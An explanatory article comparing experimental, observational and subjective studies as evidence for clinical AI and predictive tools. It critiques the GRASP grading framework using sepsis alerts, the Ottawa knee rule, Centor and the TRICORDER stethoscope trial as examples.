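# Should study design set the level of evidence for clinical AI tools? Experimental, observational and subjective studies compared

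## Three kinds of study and what each can show

A clinical AI tool is software used in patient care to predict, detect, recommend or write. Examples range from a risk score with five inputs to a language model. To decide which tools to rely on, many hospitals and guideline writers use an evidence hierarchy, which ranks study types by the strength of evidence they supposedly give. Experiments are usually at the top, observational studies in the middle and opinion at the bottom. Methodologists disagree about how far to trust that order.

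One hypothetical example is a sepsis alert in a mid-sized hospital. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills many of the people who get it, and early treatment helps. The alert calculates a risk score from the vital signs and blood results in each patient's electronic record, and pages a nurse when the score crosses a threshold. The nurse checks the patient and, if worried, calls a doctor, who may order antibiotics.

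### Accuracy and impact

People often confuse the alert's accuracy with its impact. Accuracy is whether it picks out the right patients, and impact is whether patients end up better off because the hospital switched it on.

Researchers can measure a sepsis model's accuracy from records alone, by running the software and checking its scores against who went on to develop sepsis. They usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which its vendor reports is in use at 731 US hospitals. Across 227,091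 hospital encounters in four health systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues state that they didn't design the study to test whether the model saved lives.

A tool with a good AUROC may still not save lives, because its alert has to arrive before the doctor has already noticed the problem, somebody has to act on it, and the action has to help. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Taiwanese trial in which software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients whose hearts were probably pumping weakly. New diagnoses of the condition rose from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients. Deaths within 30 days did not differ between the groups, though 30 days is a short time in which to benefit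 from a heart diagnosis.

GRASP, a framework for grading clinical predictive tools, also separates a tool's predictive performance before implementation from its impact afterwards (Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego, 2019, *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools*). The dispute over study types is about impact, since measures of predictive performance such as AUROC do not require randomisation. Measuring impact requires a comparison with what would have happened to the same patients without the tool. Nobody can observe that, and the types of study differ in what they use in its place.

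### Six ways to study the alert

In an experimental study, the investigators decide who gets the tool. If they assign it at random, the study is a randomised trial. For the imagined alert, the software could score every patient, with a computer randomly choosing at admission whether that patient's pages are sent or withheld. After a year, the investigators count the deaths in each group.

One snag is that nurses who get pages about some patients may start watching the others more closely too. Investigators therefore often randomise whole wards. In a stepped-wedge trial every ward starts with the alert silent, and the wards switch it on one group after another, in random order, until all of them have it. The SCREEN trial, which Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, tested a sepsis alert this way in five Saudi hospitals with 60,055 ward admissions. (The alert was a simple rule on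 breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning in it. The logic of the design is the same.)

A non-randomised controlled trial is an experiment in which the investigators assign the groups without randomising. They might switch the alert on in the medical wards but not in the surgical wards, or assign patients by odd and even record numbers. Using record numbers is not quite as good as flipping a coin, because anyone who knows the rule can predict which group the next patient will join. The Taiwanese heart trial allocated patients by a record identifier, and Taj and colleagues marked it down for that but still counted it among the randomised trials.

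In an observational study, investigators compare outcomes with and without the tool but do not assign its use. The easiest kind for a hospital to run is a before-after study. For the imagined alert, it would compare deaths among septic patients in the year before the alert was switched on with deaths in the year after. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) did this for an alert named COMPOSER in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, which covered 6,217 septic patients in two San Diego emergency departments. The death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model of the earlier period had projected.

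A cohort study follows a group of patients and compares those who, for whatever reason, got the tool with those who didn't. This comparison can be indirect. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed patients at five hospitals that used TREWS, an alert that asks a doctor or nurse to confirm each warning. They compared 6,877 septic patients according to whether someone had confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed in that time.

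Subjective studies rest on opinion or description. In a staff survey, nurses and doctors say how useful they find the alert. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 42 of 80 doctors in training called both their hospital's sepsis alert and its accompanying advisor tool unhelpful. In an expert panel, a few sepsis specialists would read a description of the alert and judge whether it ought to work. Neither method compares deaths with and without the tool, but the survey did reveal a problem that a death count would miss. Of the 67 trainees who found at least one of the tools unhelpful, about two-thirds complained that the alert was redundant because septic patients already had the right orders. That would be a good explanation for why an accurate alert had no impact.

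### How a comparison goes wrong

Confounding is a difference between the compared groups, other than the tool, that affects the outcome. In the TREWS comparison, for example, a doctor confirms an alert quickly when the diagnosis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and patients in those situations may do better regardless of the tool. Investigators can adjust only for factors in the record, such as age, blood results and other diseases. Taj and colleagues rated the confounding in this study as serious.

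They were easier on Escobar and colleagues (2020), who studied an alert for deteriorating patients as 19 hospitals in one health system switched it on at different dates. Hospitals still waiting for the alert served as the comparison, so a general improvement in care over those years would show up on both sides. Mortality within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower, in relative terms, where the programme was running. But the order was not random, and the hospitals that went early may have had better computing or better-staffed emergency teams. (This study is also awkward to classify. If the investigators set the order, it was an experiment, and if the hospitals' managers did, it was observational. The data would be identical.)

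Before-after studies are usually confounded by other changes over time. The COMPOSER study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when much else was changing in emergency departments. Its analysis adjusted for patient volume, illness severity, season and the long-run trend, but it had no comparison department without the alert over the same months, so another change made at the same time as the alert's introduction could explain the result.

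Random allocation prevents this problem, because a coin flip has no connection with how sick a patient is or with anything else about that patient, recorded or not. Timing can still bias a stepped-wedge trial, however, because patients with the alert come later, on average, than patients without it. SCREEN also ran through the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises intensive-care research, 3.2% of patients died in hospital with the alert visible and 3.1% with it hidden. The trial's headline result, a 15% relative reduction in deaths, comes entirely from adjustment for ward and period. The adjusted result may well be right, since the later patients were sicker (11.8% arrived with a COVID-19 diagnosis, against 5.2%). But it depends on a statistical model, which is the usual complaint about observational studies, even though the trial was randomised.

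Selection problems arise from who gets included in the comparison. Suppose that before the alert the hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. The alert then prompts doctors to diagnose 50 milder cases they would previously have missed, of whom 2 die. The death rate falls from 20% to under 15% (22 in 150), although no patient's outcome has changed. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* reports a similar shift at a real hospital, where the patients identified after the alert was introduced were less ill than those identified before. The study still found fewer deaths after adjusting for the measured differences, but by then the hospital had also set up a sepsis response team, so the result can't be attributed to the alert alone.

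Chance error is error due to luck. If the alert does nothing and 15% of septic patients die either way, a trial with 200 patients on each side will have about 30 deaths per side, but luck alone will put the two counts seven or more apart in over a third of such trials. Larger studies shrink this error, and a confidence interval shows how much of it remains. For COMPOSER's 1.9-point reduction, the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.5 points. Larger studies don't reduce error from confounding or selection, so a very large study with a bad comparison gives a precise but wrong estimate.

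Blinding means keeping people in the study from knowing who got the tool. The hospital can blind its patients and the clerk who extracts the outcomes, but it can't blind a nurse who has to answer the tool's pages. This matters more for an outcome that requires judgement, such as "suspected sepsis", than for death, which everyone would record the same way. A doctor who has just read an alert may judge differently whether a patient has suspected sepsis.

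Risk of bias is the chance that flaws like these, in a study's design or conduct, push the result away from the truth. Reviewers assess it with checklists. The standard one for randomised trials, RoB 2, covers five areas: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. Its counterpart for non-randomised studies, ROBINS-I, covers seven, the first of which is confounding. The worst area largely determines the overall rating, so a trial can randomise adequately and still be rated at high risk of bias. The Taiwanese heart trial was rated at high risk mainly because its investigators changed the definition of their main outcome after registering it.

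A study with little bias has internal validity, meaning that its answer is right for the patients in it. A study has external validity if its answer also holds elsewhere. Randomisation protects internal validity but does not particularly help external validity. The imagined hospital might run a flawless trial and learn nothing useful for a nearby hospital where nurses already check every patient hourly. Even a model's accuracy may not hold at another hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the Epic model's threshold at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, on the same 100-point scale.

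### Where the ranking came from

The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination created the first well-known hierarchy in 1979 to grade the evidence for the contents of a routine check-up. Level I required at least one randomised trial. Level II covered well-designed cohort and case-control studies (a case-control study starts with people who have the disease and looks back for causes), along with comparisons between times or places. Level III was the opinion of respected authorities. The US Preventive Services Task Force adapted the scheme in 1988, and medicine now has more than 80 such hierarchies.

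People were sorting evidence into experiment, observation and opinion long before they applied these categories to clinical AI, and they also use them well outside the clinic. NASA's *Human Health and Performance Risks of Space Exploration Missions* (2009) sorts evidence on dangers to astronauts into four categories: randomised controlled trials, controlled studies without randomisation, non-experimental observations, and expert opinion. The boundaries between categories differ from scheme to scheme. NASA's second category, for example, includes cohort and case-control studies, which most people would call observational. The editors told contributors that they need not treat the categories as a ranking where that would obscure the evidence.

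That was sensible, because little of the evidence on spaceflight could ever reach the top category. Ward, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) point out in *Levels of evidence for human system risk evaluation* that fewer than 700 people have flown in space, and randomised trials there are exceedingly rare. They also describe problems with a different scale that NASA's Human System Risk Board used for a time. Reviewers could assign a level without first appraising the studies, and weak work sometimes entered the evidence base with no discussion of its limits. The board now asks its experts to judge the quality of the evidence before they assign a level.

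Clinical AI has a milder form of the same difficulty. Taj and colleagues found only nine studies that compared care with and without a working AI tool in adult internal medicine. Four reported fewer deaths, and three of those were not randomised. How much weight a hospital should give these results depends on whether study design should set the level of evidence even when the studies differ in quality. One position is to rank by design, as GRASP does, so that a tool with experimental support outranks one with only observational support. Another is to let design set the starting grade and then raise or lower it for the quality of the studies, as in GRADE, the system most guideline bodies use. The third is to drop the single ranking and ask which kind of study best answers the particular question about the tool.

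## How the GRASP framework grades tools by study type

GRASP (Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools) is meant to reduce how much clinicians and guideline developers have to read about a tool. Khalifa and colleagues counted 426 tools on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, and 107 of them made predictions about individual patients. A guideline writer who wants to recommend one of these may face dozens of studies of very uneven quality. Under GRASP, researchers review the studies once and give the tool a short code, such as A1 or C2, with a detailed report attached. According to the summary of the doctoral thesis behind the framework, *Developing an evidence-based framework for grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools*, researchers are meant to do the grading and clinicians and guideline developers to use the results.

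### Letters and numbers

The letter in the code gives the phase that research on the tool has reached. In phase C, researchers have tested only the tool's predictive performance. In phase B, they have tested how easy it is to use, or estimated what it would achieve if a hospital adopted it (with an economic model, for example). In phase A, they have studied its effect after a hospital put it into use. The number ranks the evidence within the phase.

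| Grade | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| A1 | Experimental studies of impact |
| A2 | Observational studies of impact |
| A3 | Only subjective or descriptive studies of impact |
| B1 | Tests of usability |
| B2 | Estimates of potential effect |
| C1 | Accuracy tests on several outside groups of patients |
| C2 | An accuracy test on one outside group |
| C3 | Accuracy tests only within the development data |

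Study type sets the level only in phase A. Khalifa and colleagues took the order of study types from GRADE's starting levels but left out its detailed quality criteria "for simplicity". Effect sizes and possible biases go into the detailed report but don't affect the level. The order of A1, A2 and A3 therefore assumes that studies of each type are about equally well done. In later papers, the group asks for at least one experimental study "of good quality" before a tool gets A1, but doesn't say how a reviewer should judge quality.

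### The direction of the evidence

Reviewers also assign a direction to each level that has any studies, based on the studies' conclusions. For impact, a study is positive if it found that the tool helped, equivocal if it found no benefit, and negative if it found harm. The direction is positive if every study is positive and negative if none is, so a few studies too small to detect an effect count the same as a few that found patients worse off. Otherwise, the evidence is mixed, and reviewers follow a separate protocol.

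According to the appendix to the GRASP paper, *Phases, Criteria, and Measures of Evaluation*, reviewers check how closely each study matches the tool's intended patients and purpose, and judge its quality by sample size, data collection, study methods and "credibility of institute or authors". Matching studies of high quality form the top class, non-matching studies of low quality form the bottom class, and the rest go in the middle. One study in the top class outweighs any number in the classes below. When studies in the same class disagree, reviewers count them, and the larger group sets the direction of the evidence. If the count is tied, reviewers turn to the other classes. If those are empty, they compare the results themselves, so the size of an effect can decide the direction only after a tied count.

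The final grade is the highest phase, and within it the highest level, where the evidence is positive or where mixed evidence leans positive.

### Three gradings

Khalifa and colleagues demonstrated the framework on five tools picked at random from the 107. The Ottawa knee rule, a five-item checklist for deciding whether an injured knee needs an X-ray, was the only one to get A1. Khalifa and colleagues support that grade with two non-randomised controlled trials and no randomised ones.

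*Implementation of the Ottawa Knee Rule for the Use of Radiography* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1997) compared four emergency departments over two years. Doctors at two of the hospitals learned the rule between the first year and the second, and the share of their knee patients sent for X-ray fell from 77.6% to 57.1%. At the other two hospitals the share barely changed, from 76.9% to 75.9%. Including those hospitals makes this a much better study than a plain before-after comparison, though two hospitals on each side is still not many.

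The other study is an odd fit. *An economic analysis of the Ottawa knee rule* (1999) is a decision analysis, a calculation of the average cost per patient with and without the rule. Its inputs came from published data and an expert panel. By GRASP's own definitions, a calculated effect belongs in phase B. The appendix describes the study as a controlled trial at two hospitals and credits it with the fall from 77.6% to 57.1%, which is Stiell and colleagues' result. (An online index files the paper under "controlled clinical trial", which may explain the mistake.)

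The appendix also lists shorter visits (85.7 minutes against 118.8) as an effect of the rule. Stiell and colleagues got those figures by comparing patients without fractures who skipped the X-ray with similar patients who had one, and people who skip an X-ray tend to leave sooner whatever the reason. The rule still gets an A1 because the 1997 trial is enough. But a reader who saw only the code, or even the summary table, would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

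Wells' criteria estimate how likely a patient is to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, so that doctors can skip the CT scan when the risk is low. The only evidence of the tool's impact came from a before-after study at a South African teaching hospital, where the share of inappropriate scans fell from 82.6% to 69.3%. Wells' criteria received a grade of A2 based on this study, which had no comparison hospital.

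The Centor score estimates whether a sore throat comes from streptococcal bacteria, which antibiotics can treat. Khalifa and colleagues found five studies of its impact and counted one as positive, McIsaac and Goel's *Effect of an Explicit Decision-Support Tool on Decisions to Prescribe Antibiotics* (1998). McIsaac and Goel sent forms to 450 family physicians to fill in during one sore-throat visit. Some physicians, chosen at random, got a form that made them work through a modified version of the score. Khalifa and colleagues report a 22% reduction in antibiotic prescribing in this study and no reduction in the other four, three of which were randomised trials.

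The evidence in phase A was therefore negative overall, so the grade fell back to phase B, where Centor got B1 for a usability study with positive results. In that study, ten primary care providers thought aloud while using the score, and eight tried it in simulated visits.

One of the four negative studies doesn't belong in the count. In *A clinical score to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use*, McIsaac, White and colleagues (1998) developed and validated a sore-throat score at a family medicine clinic and compared its recommendations with experienced doctors' decisions. That comparison couldn't show whether doctors who used the score prescribed less. Khalifa and colleagues also missed *Effect on Antibiotic Prescribing of Repeated Clinical Prompts* (2002), a randomised trial among Ontario family physicians.

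Centor's poor mark for impact is still probably fair. In a later German trial, *Influence of a guideline or an additional rapid strep test*, promoting a guideline that recommended the Centor score or McIsaac's version of it did not reduce prescribing, though some doctors in the comparison group may have used a score too, which would hide an effect. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 46% of patients, although only 15% had the bacteria. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence still recommends the Centor score as one of two rules for sore throat, according to Seeley, Fanshawe and colleagues (2021) in *Diagnostic accuracy of Fever-PAIN and Centor criteria for bacterial throat infection*.

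### Failed trials and missing trials

Centor got a B1 after several randomised trials, while Wells' criteria got an A2 without any. A tool with disappointing results in randomised trials can thus rank below one that has never been through such a trial. It would even rank below a tool with an A3, a grade that could rest on a favourable report from an expert panel.

Centor's low rank is reasonable, since a tool that fails to change prescribing should lose marks for impact. But Wells' criteria might have failed too, and nobody can tell from the grade. A hospital comparing the two codes would be comparing a tool known to have failed with one whose impact is unknown.

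It is also unclear how a failed trial would now affect the grade of Wells' criteria. Khalifa and colleagues give each level its own direction and base the final grade on the highest level with positive evidence. If three good randomised trials found next year that the criteria made no difference to scanning, level A1 would be negative, but the favourable South African study would still be the only one at level A2, so the final grade would still be A2. Read literally, the rule lets a tool keep a grade based on a favourable observational study however many trials are unfavourable, which is strange for a framework that ranks experiments highest.

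The reviewers may not have applied it so literally. For Centor, the appendix lists an observational study in the same row as the randomised trials, as if the reviewers had assessed all phase A studies together. If that is the practice, Wells' criteria would lose their A2 because of the trials. That is a better result, but it gives a tool's developers a reason to stop after one encouraging before-after study, because a successful trial would raise the grade by one level and a failed one could lower it by a whole phase.

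### Counting conclusions

Khalifa and colleagues argue that studies of predictive tools differ too much in design, patients and outcomes for their results to be combined into one number, so they count the studies' conclusions instead. They concede that this makes the direction of the evidence partly subjective, and note that positive results are more likely to be published.

Counting positive and negative studies can give a badly wrong answer even when every study is honest and published. Suppose a sepsis alert cuts deaths among septic patients from 15% to 12%, and five hospitals each test it in a trial with 500 patients per group. Each trial would have only about a 28% chance of a statistically significant result. If the investigators report "no benefit" whenever they miss significance, the chance that at least three of the five trials are positive is about 14%, so reviewers who count will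 reach the wrong answer roughly six times in seven. If they pooled the same 5,000 patients, they would have about an 87% chance of detecting the benefit. More trials of the same size make the count worse, because each one is more likely than not to be counted as negative.

The argument from variety has some force, because the Centor studies didn't all test the same form of the score and an average across them might mean little. But counting studies also requires them to be comparable. If two studies address questions too different to average, it's hard to see why one result should cancel out the other.

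The CHALICE rule, which helps doctors decide which children with head injuries need a CT scan, shows the difficulty of grading mixed evidence. Khalifa and Gallego (2019), in *Grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools for paediatric head injury*, found six studies that estimated its potential effect. Two predicted that the rule would increase scanning, and four predicted that it would safely reduce unnecessary scans at reasonable cost. The reviewers judged the mixed evidence positive and gave the rule B2. Both groups of studies could be right, because a fixed rule will raise the number of scans in a hospital that scans few children and lower it in one that scans nearly all of them. A hospital can't determine which case it resembles from the four-to-two count.

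### Is A1 better than A2?

Khalifa and colleagues anticipated some of these complaints. They describe the grade as a code, "not an ordinal quantity", and say that an A1 tool isn't always better than an A2 tool. A hospital might reasonably prefer a tool that improved patient safety in two observational studies to one that cut costs in a single experiment. They also expect users to open the detailed report, which shows the direction of the evidence at each level, including the failed trials in Centor's case.

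This is a good answer to anyone who treats the code as the whole assessment, and the example is sound because safety and cost are different goals. It fits less well with how the group uses the grades elsewhere. The same paper calls Ottawa's grade the highest and the C1 given to the LACE index, a readmission score, the lowest. When the group later measured agreement between graders, it chose a rank correlation because the grades were ordinal. And the framework exists because clinicians don't have time to study the evidence on every tool, so many of them will presumably read only the code.

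### The expert survey and the revision

In *Validating and Updating GRASP*, Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019) asked 882 researchers who had published on predictive tools or decision support what they thought of the criteria, and 81 gave valid responses. They rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement ranking impact evidence from experimental to observational to subjective averaged 4.18 (4.16 in the first version of the paper), the second-lowest score of the eight. The standard deviation was 1.14. It would have been at most about 0.5 if everyone had answered 4 or 5, so some respondents must have been neutral or opposed. The statement was also easy to accept, since respondents had only to agree that the evidence level "could be" high for experimental studies.

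Respondents were more critical of the framework in their written comments. Of the 64 who commented, 57 wanted the detailed report to include the method and quality of each impact study. Thirteen suggested adding a measure of the strength of the evidence within each level. They pointed out that a case series (a description of several patients) is very different from a large prospective cohort study, although both are observational, and that experiments vary in the same way.

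The group responded with a strength-of-evidence protocol, which labels each study strong, medium or weak. The label gives readers of the detailed report more information but doesn't change the ranking, because the definitions of A1, A2 and A3 still depend on study type. The new template also has space for a short description of the main benefit, such as "Grade A2 - Efficiency", so readers can at least see that two tools may have improved different things.

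The protocol uses the same two criteria as before, match and quality, and quality again includes the credibility of the institution and authors. The quality judgement draws on methods, sample size and data collection, but also on the number of authors, the journal's impact factor and whether a research network supported the work. A reviewer can't learn from a journal's impact factor whether the sicker patients were in one group or whether the investigators switched their main outcome, both of which risk-of-bias checklists cover. Well-known teams may do more careful work on average, but the reviewer can assess the study itself.

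Khalifa and Gallego found a related pattern when they graded 14 head-injury rules for children. The grades did not correlate with the rules' sensitivity (how many injured children a rule catches) or specificity (how many uninjured children it clears). They correlated strongly with how often other papers cited the rule, how many studies discussed it, how many patients went into its development and how many researchers developed it. The top rule, PECARN, had 32 authors and appeared in *The Lancet*. It got A2 because two of three observational studies reached positive conclusions.

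Khalifa and Gallego take this as a sign that better-resourced teams produce better tools. That may be part of it, and accuracy figures from a tool's own development data deserve little trust. The Da Dalt rule had the best figures, with 100% sensitivity and 87% specificity, but its developers hadn't clearly reported an internal validation and nobody had tested it on outside patients. Its bottom grade of C0, which the revision added for tools without adequate internal validation, looks right. But attention to a tool would produce the same correlations, because a tool can't reach phase A until somebody pays to study it in use, and people are more likely to fund studies of a famous one. Khalifa and Gallego also write that they chose not to look at the details of every study, which makes it harder to know whether a high grade reflects good evidence or just a lot of it.

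### Where graders disagreed

To test whether other people would assign the same grades, Khalifa and colleagues trained two researchers for four hours each and gave them eight tools to grade, with all the published evidence. The two researchers gave identical grades to six of the eight tools. They differed by one level on Centor and on the Ottawa knee rule, which one researcher graded A1, as Khalifa and colleagues had, and the other graded A2. Their grades had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the tools ranged from C0 to A1, and over a range that wide a correlation stays high even when graders differ by a level.

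The graders' disagreement about Ottawa matters more than its size suggests. Only two of the eight tools, Ottawa and PECARN, ended up in phase A, so only their final grades depended on telling an experimental study from an observational one.

The appendix gives no reasons for the marks, so any explanation is a guess, but the most likely one is the design of the 1997 trial. The investigators compared hospitals before and after a training programme, without randomisation. The study could be classed as a controlled trial because it had comparison hospitals and a planned intervention, or as observational because it made a before-after comparison. GRASP's template accepts non-randomised controlled trials in A1, which supports the authors' grade.

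The revised template is still ambiguous, because it lists "quasi-experimental" studies as experimental, and many methodologists use that term for before-after studies of a planned change. The South African study of Wells' criteria is a "before-and-after intervention study" according to the appendix to the original paper, so Wells' criteria could arguably be graded A1 as well. The 19-hospital alert for deteriorating patients could likewise be graded A1 or A2, depending on who decided the order in which the hospitals introduced it.

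### An experiment on the framework itself

In 2019 the group ran a randomised experiment to find out whether GRASP helps people choose tools. Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego Luxan (2020), in *Evaluating the Impact of the Grading and Assessment of Predictive Tools Framework*, invited 3,282 professionals and got 194 valid responses (5.9%). Participants imagined that they ran a busy emergency department and had to pick the best of five head-injury rules, once for children and once for adults. For one choice they had GRASP's summary and reports, and for the other they had basic facts about each rule and the papers that first described it. They could search the internet both times. The researchers randomised the order and which set of rules came with GRASP.

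Participants chose correctly 53.7% of the time without GRASP and 88.1% of the time with it. The gain was larger among participants unfamiliar with head-injury rules (from 36% to 85%) than among those who knew them (from 67% to 90%). Participants also felt more confident with GRASP. They seemed to finish faster, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The weak point is how the investigators defined a correct answer. In advance, they chose the rules that were the most validated in the literature or implemented in practice, which were PECARN for children and either of two rules for adults. GRASP assigns its grades by nearly the same criteria. The task was to find the rule with the most validation and implementation, and participants with GRASP had a summary of both for each rule. The papers that first described the rules could hardly contain that information, because the later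 studies didn't exist yet.

The experiment shows that the summary is readable and that people, including those who don't know the field, can use it to find the top-graded tool. This is useful evidence, since a confusing summary would have failed, but it can't show that they chose a better tool for patients. A stronger test would compare GRASP with a plain list of the studies on each rule, and would take the right answers from experts who had appraised those studies without seeing the grades. The trial also illustrates the limits of grading by study type. A ranking by design would place it at the top because it was randomised, but randomisation did not correct the choice of outcome.

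Of the 122 participants who commented on whether the summary was useful, 108 said it was. One health professional called it "oversimplified and missing some important parameters", and another wanted to know more about each tool's strengths and weaknesses.

### GRASP and machine learning

Khalifa and colleagues meant the framework to cover everything from paper checklists to machine learning, but most of the tools they graded are simple rules. One exception was a 2016 machine-learning model that predicts hospital deaths among emergency patients with sepsis. They graded it C3, as did both researchers in the reliability test, because its developers had tested it only on their own data.

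For AI tools already in use, the choice of outcome can matter more than the type of study. COMPOSER and TREWS, two machine-learning sepsis alerts with observational evidence of fewer deaths, would both get A2. The grade for the Taiwanese software that reads heart tracings is less clear, because GRASP has no rule for deciding which outcome counts. Its trial was experimental, so a reviewer who took the rise in new diagnoses as the main result would give the software A1. A reviewer who took survival as the main result would call the same trial equivocal, and the grade would fall to whatever the usability or accuracy studies supported. Neither grade would reflect the high risk of bias that Taj and colleagues found in the trial.

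## The case for ranking experiments first

GRASP leaves out most of what a careful reader would want to know about a study. People who rank by design accept this because they think the ranking keeps the most important fact, which is how some patients came to get the tool and others didn't. If patients are assigned at random, the groups differ at the start only by luck, which statisticians know how to measure. Otherwise, the groups may also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Readers can often spot a badly run trial from its report, but a careful observational study can be wrong without anything in the paper showing it.

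### What random allocation does

Suppose the imagined sepsis alert has no effect. The hospital treats 3,000 patients with sepsis, and one in five is frail in a way the electronic record doesn't capture. Of the frail patients, 30% die, compared with 7.5% of the others, so the overall death rate is 12%.

If a computer randomly picks which patients' pages go out, each group of 1,500 will have about 300 frail patients. In about 95% of such trials, the two groups' shares of frail patients will differ by at most 3 percentage points, and a 3-point gap would change the difference in death rates by only 0.7 points. The same reasoning applies to every other cause of death, including causes that doctors haven't discovered.

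Some of those causes will be out of balance in any single trial, but the confidence interval allows for this. With 1,500 patients in each group, it extends about 2.3 percentage points either side of the measured difference. That width reflects how much two death rates tend to differ when chance alone forms the groups, whatever the patients die of. The interval will contain the true effect in about 95% of trials, even if the investigator has never thought about frailty.

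Now suppose doctors decide whether to act on the alert, and do so more readily for robust patients because frail patients often have confusion and low blood pressure already. Doctors act for half the patients, of whom 15% are frail, compared with 25% of the rest. Then 10.9% of the first group die and 13.1% of the second, so a useless alert seems to prevent more than two deaths per hundred patients. Even with 150,000 patients in each group, the interval for this difference would run from 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points, although the alert's true effect is zero.

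### Why adjustment can't promise the same

If the record did capture frailty, an analyst could compare treated and untreated patients who were similarly frail, and the false benefit would disappear. There are dozens of such factors, so researchers often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with those recorded characteristics would get the treatment. They then compare treated and untreated patients with similar scores. This balances the factors in the score, but it balances others only to the extent that they correlate with recorded ones, as frailty partly does with age. The interval around an adjusted result is also calculated as if the analyst left out nothing important.

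Researchers can probe that assumption, but they seldom do. Grosman and Scott (2022), in *Quality of observational studies of clinical interventions*, appraised 50 observational studies of treatments, 49 of them from two prominent American journals. All 50 used appropriate statistical methods to make the groups comparable. Only 14% included a full analysis of how much bias an unmeasured confounder could still have caused, and 8% fully met the criterion for falsification tests, in which researchers look for an effect that the treatment couldn't have had. For example, if patients whose doctors confirmed a sepsis alert quickly also had fewer road accidents the next year, the groups must differ in some way other than the alert. The studies dated from 2012 to 2018, and their quality didn't improve over that time.

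An unchecked result can still be right, and Grosman and Scott note that observational studies often agree with trials of the same treatment. But they also note that influential observational studies kept scores of practices in use for decades before trials showed that the practices were useless or harmful. People who rank by design give the second point more weight, because nobody could tell in advance which observational results would fail.

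### A before-after study with a neighbour

Suppose the alert goes live at the start of a year. The death rate among septic patients was 12% in the year before and is 10% in the year after. A similar hospital across the city has no alert, and its rate falls from 12% to 10.2% over the same two years.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with the alert | 12.0% | 10.0% | −2.0 points |
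| Hospital without it | 12.0% | 10.2% | −1.8 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.2 points |

A before-after study attributes the whole 2-point fall in mortality to the alert. With 3,000 septic patients a year, that is 60 fewer deaths. The 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the hospital could report a statistically significant benefit. But mortality also fell by 1.8 points at the hospital without the alert. Perhaps a national campaign had led staff to give antibiotics sooner, or both hospitals had begun to record milder infections as sepsis. Subtracting that fall leaves 0.2 points for the alert, or six fewer deaths a year. The interval around that figure runs from a 2.4-point fall to a 2.0-point rise, so the data are compatible with an alert that helps, does nothing or does harm.

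The second calculation is much better than the first, but it still assumes that the two hospitals would have improved equally without the alert. If the neighbour hired ten extra nurses that year, 0.2 points understates the alert's effect. Assigning the alert to one of the two hospitals by coin toss wouldn't solve this, because one of them would still have the extra nurses. Chance differences between groups even out only over many units, so investigators randomise patients or dozens of wards.

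However, GRASP also gives A1 to experiments without randomisation, such as the four-hospital study of the Ottawa knee rule. The argument from chance doesn't apply to those, so anyone who ranks experiments first because of it should put randomised trials on a level of their own.

### Confounding in clinical AI

Advocates of trials have extra reasons to worry about software. A hospital that switches on an alert usually also trains the nurses and appoints somebody to watch the response times, so a before-after study measures the effect of the whole package. A trial does too if the comparison wards get none of the training, because randomisation makes the groups comparable but doesn't separate the effects of the package's parts. The first hospitals to volunteer are also likely to be the keen ones, whose patients might have done well anyway.

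A further problem is that clinicians choose whether to act on a tool's output. A patient given a drug has usually taken it, but a page to a nurse works only if the nurse acts on it. Analysts are then tempted to compare the patients for whom staff used the tool with those for whom they didn't, as in the TREWS study of quickly confirmed alerts. One recent trial directly shows how misleading that comparison can be.

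### The TRICORDER trial

The TRICORDER trial tested a stethoscope, made by the American company Eko Health, with software that listens for heart failure, irregular rhythm and valve disease. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) describes the accuracy of such devices as robust. The investigators randomly assigned 96 of 205 British general practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and the other 109 carried on as usual. The first group had 701,933 registered patients and the second had 851,242 (Hinze, *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*).

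Over the following 12 months, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the device. According to Eko Health's press release *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), heart failure was detected 2.3 times as often among patients examined with it.

Kelshiker and colleagues also compared the practices as chance had assigned them, whether or not the doctors used the device. This is an intention-to-treat analysis, and it is the one that keeps the benefit of randomising. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices with the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.02. Supplying the device had not led to more diagnoses. (The raw counts in Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, 1,342 and 1,984, work out at 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients. That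 gap is wider than 0.94 implies, so the analysis evidently allowed for other differences between the practices.)

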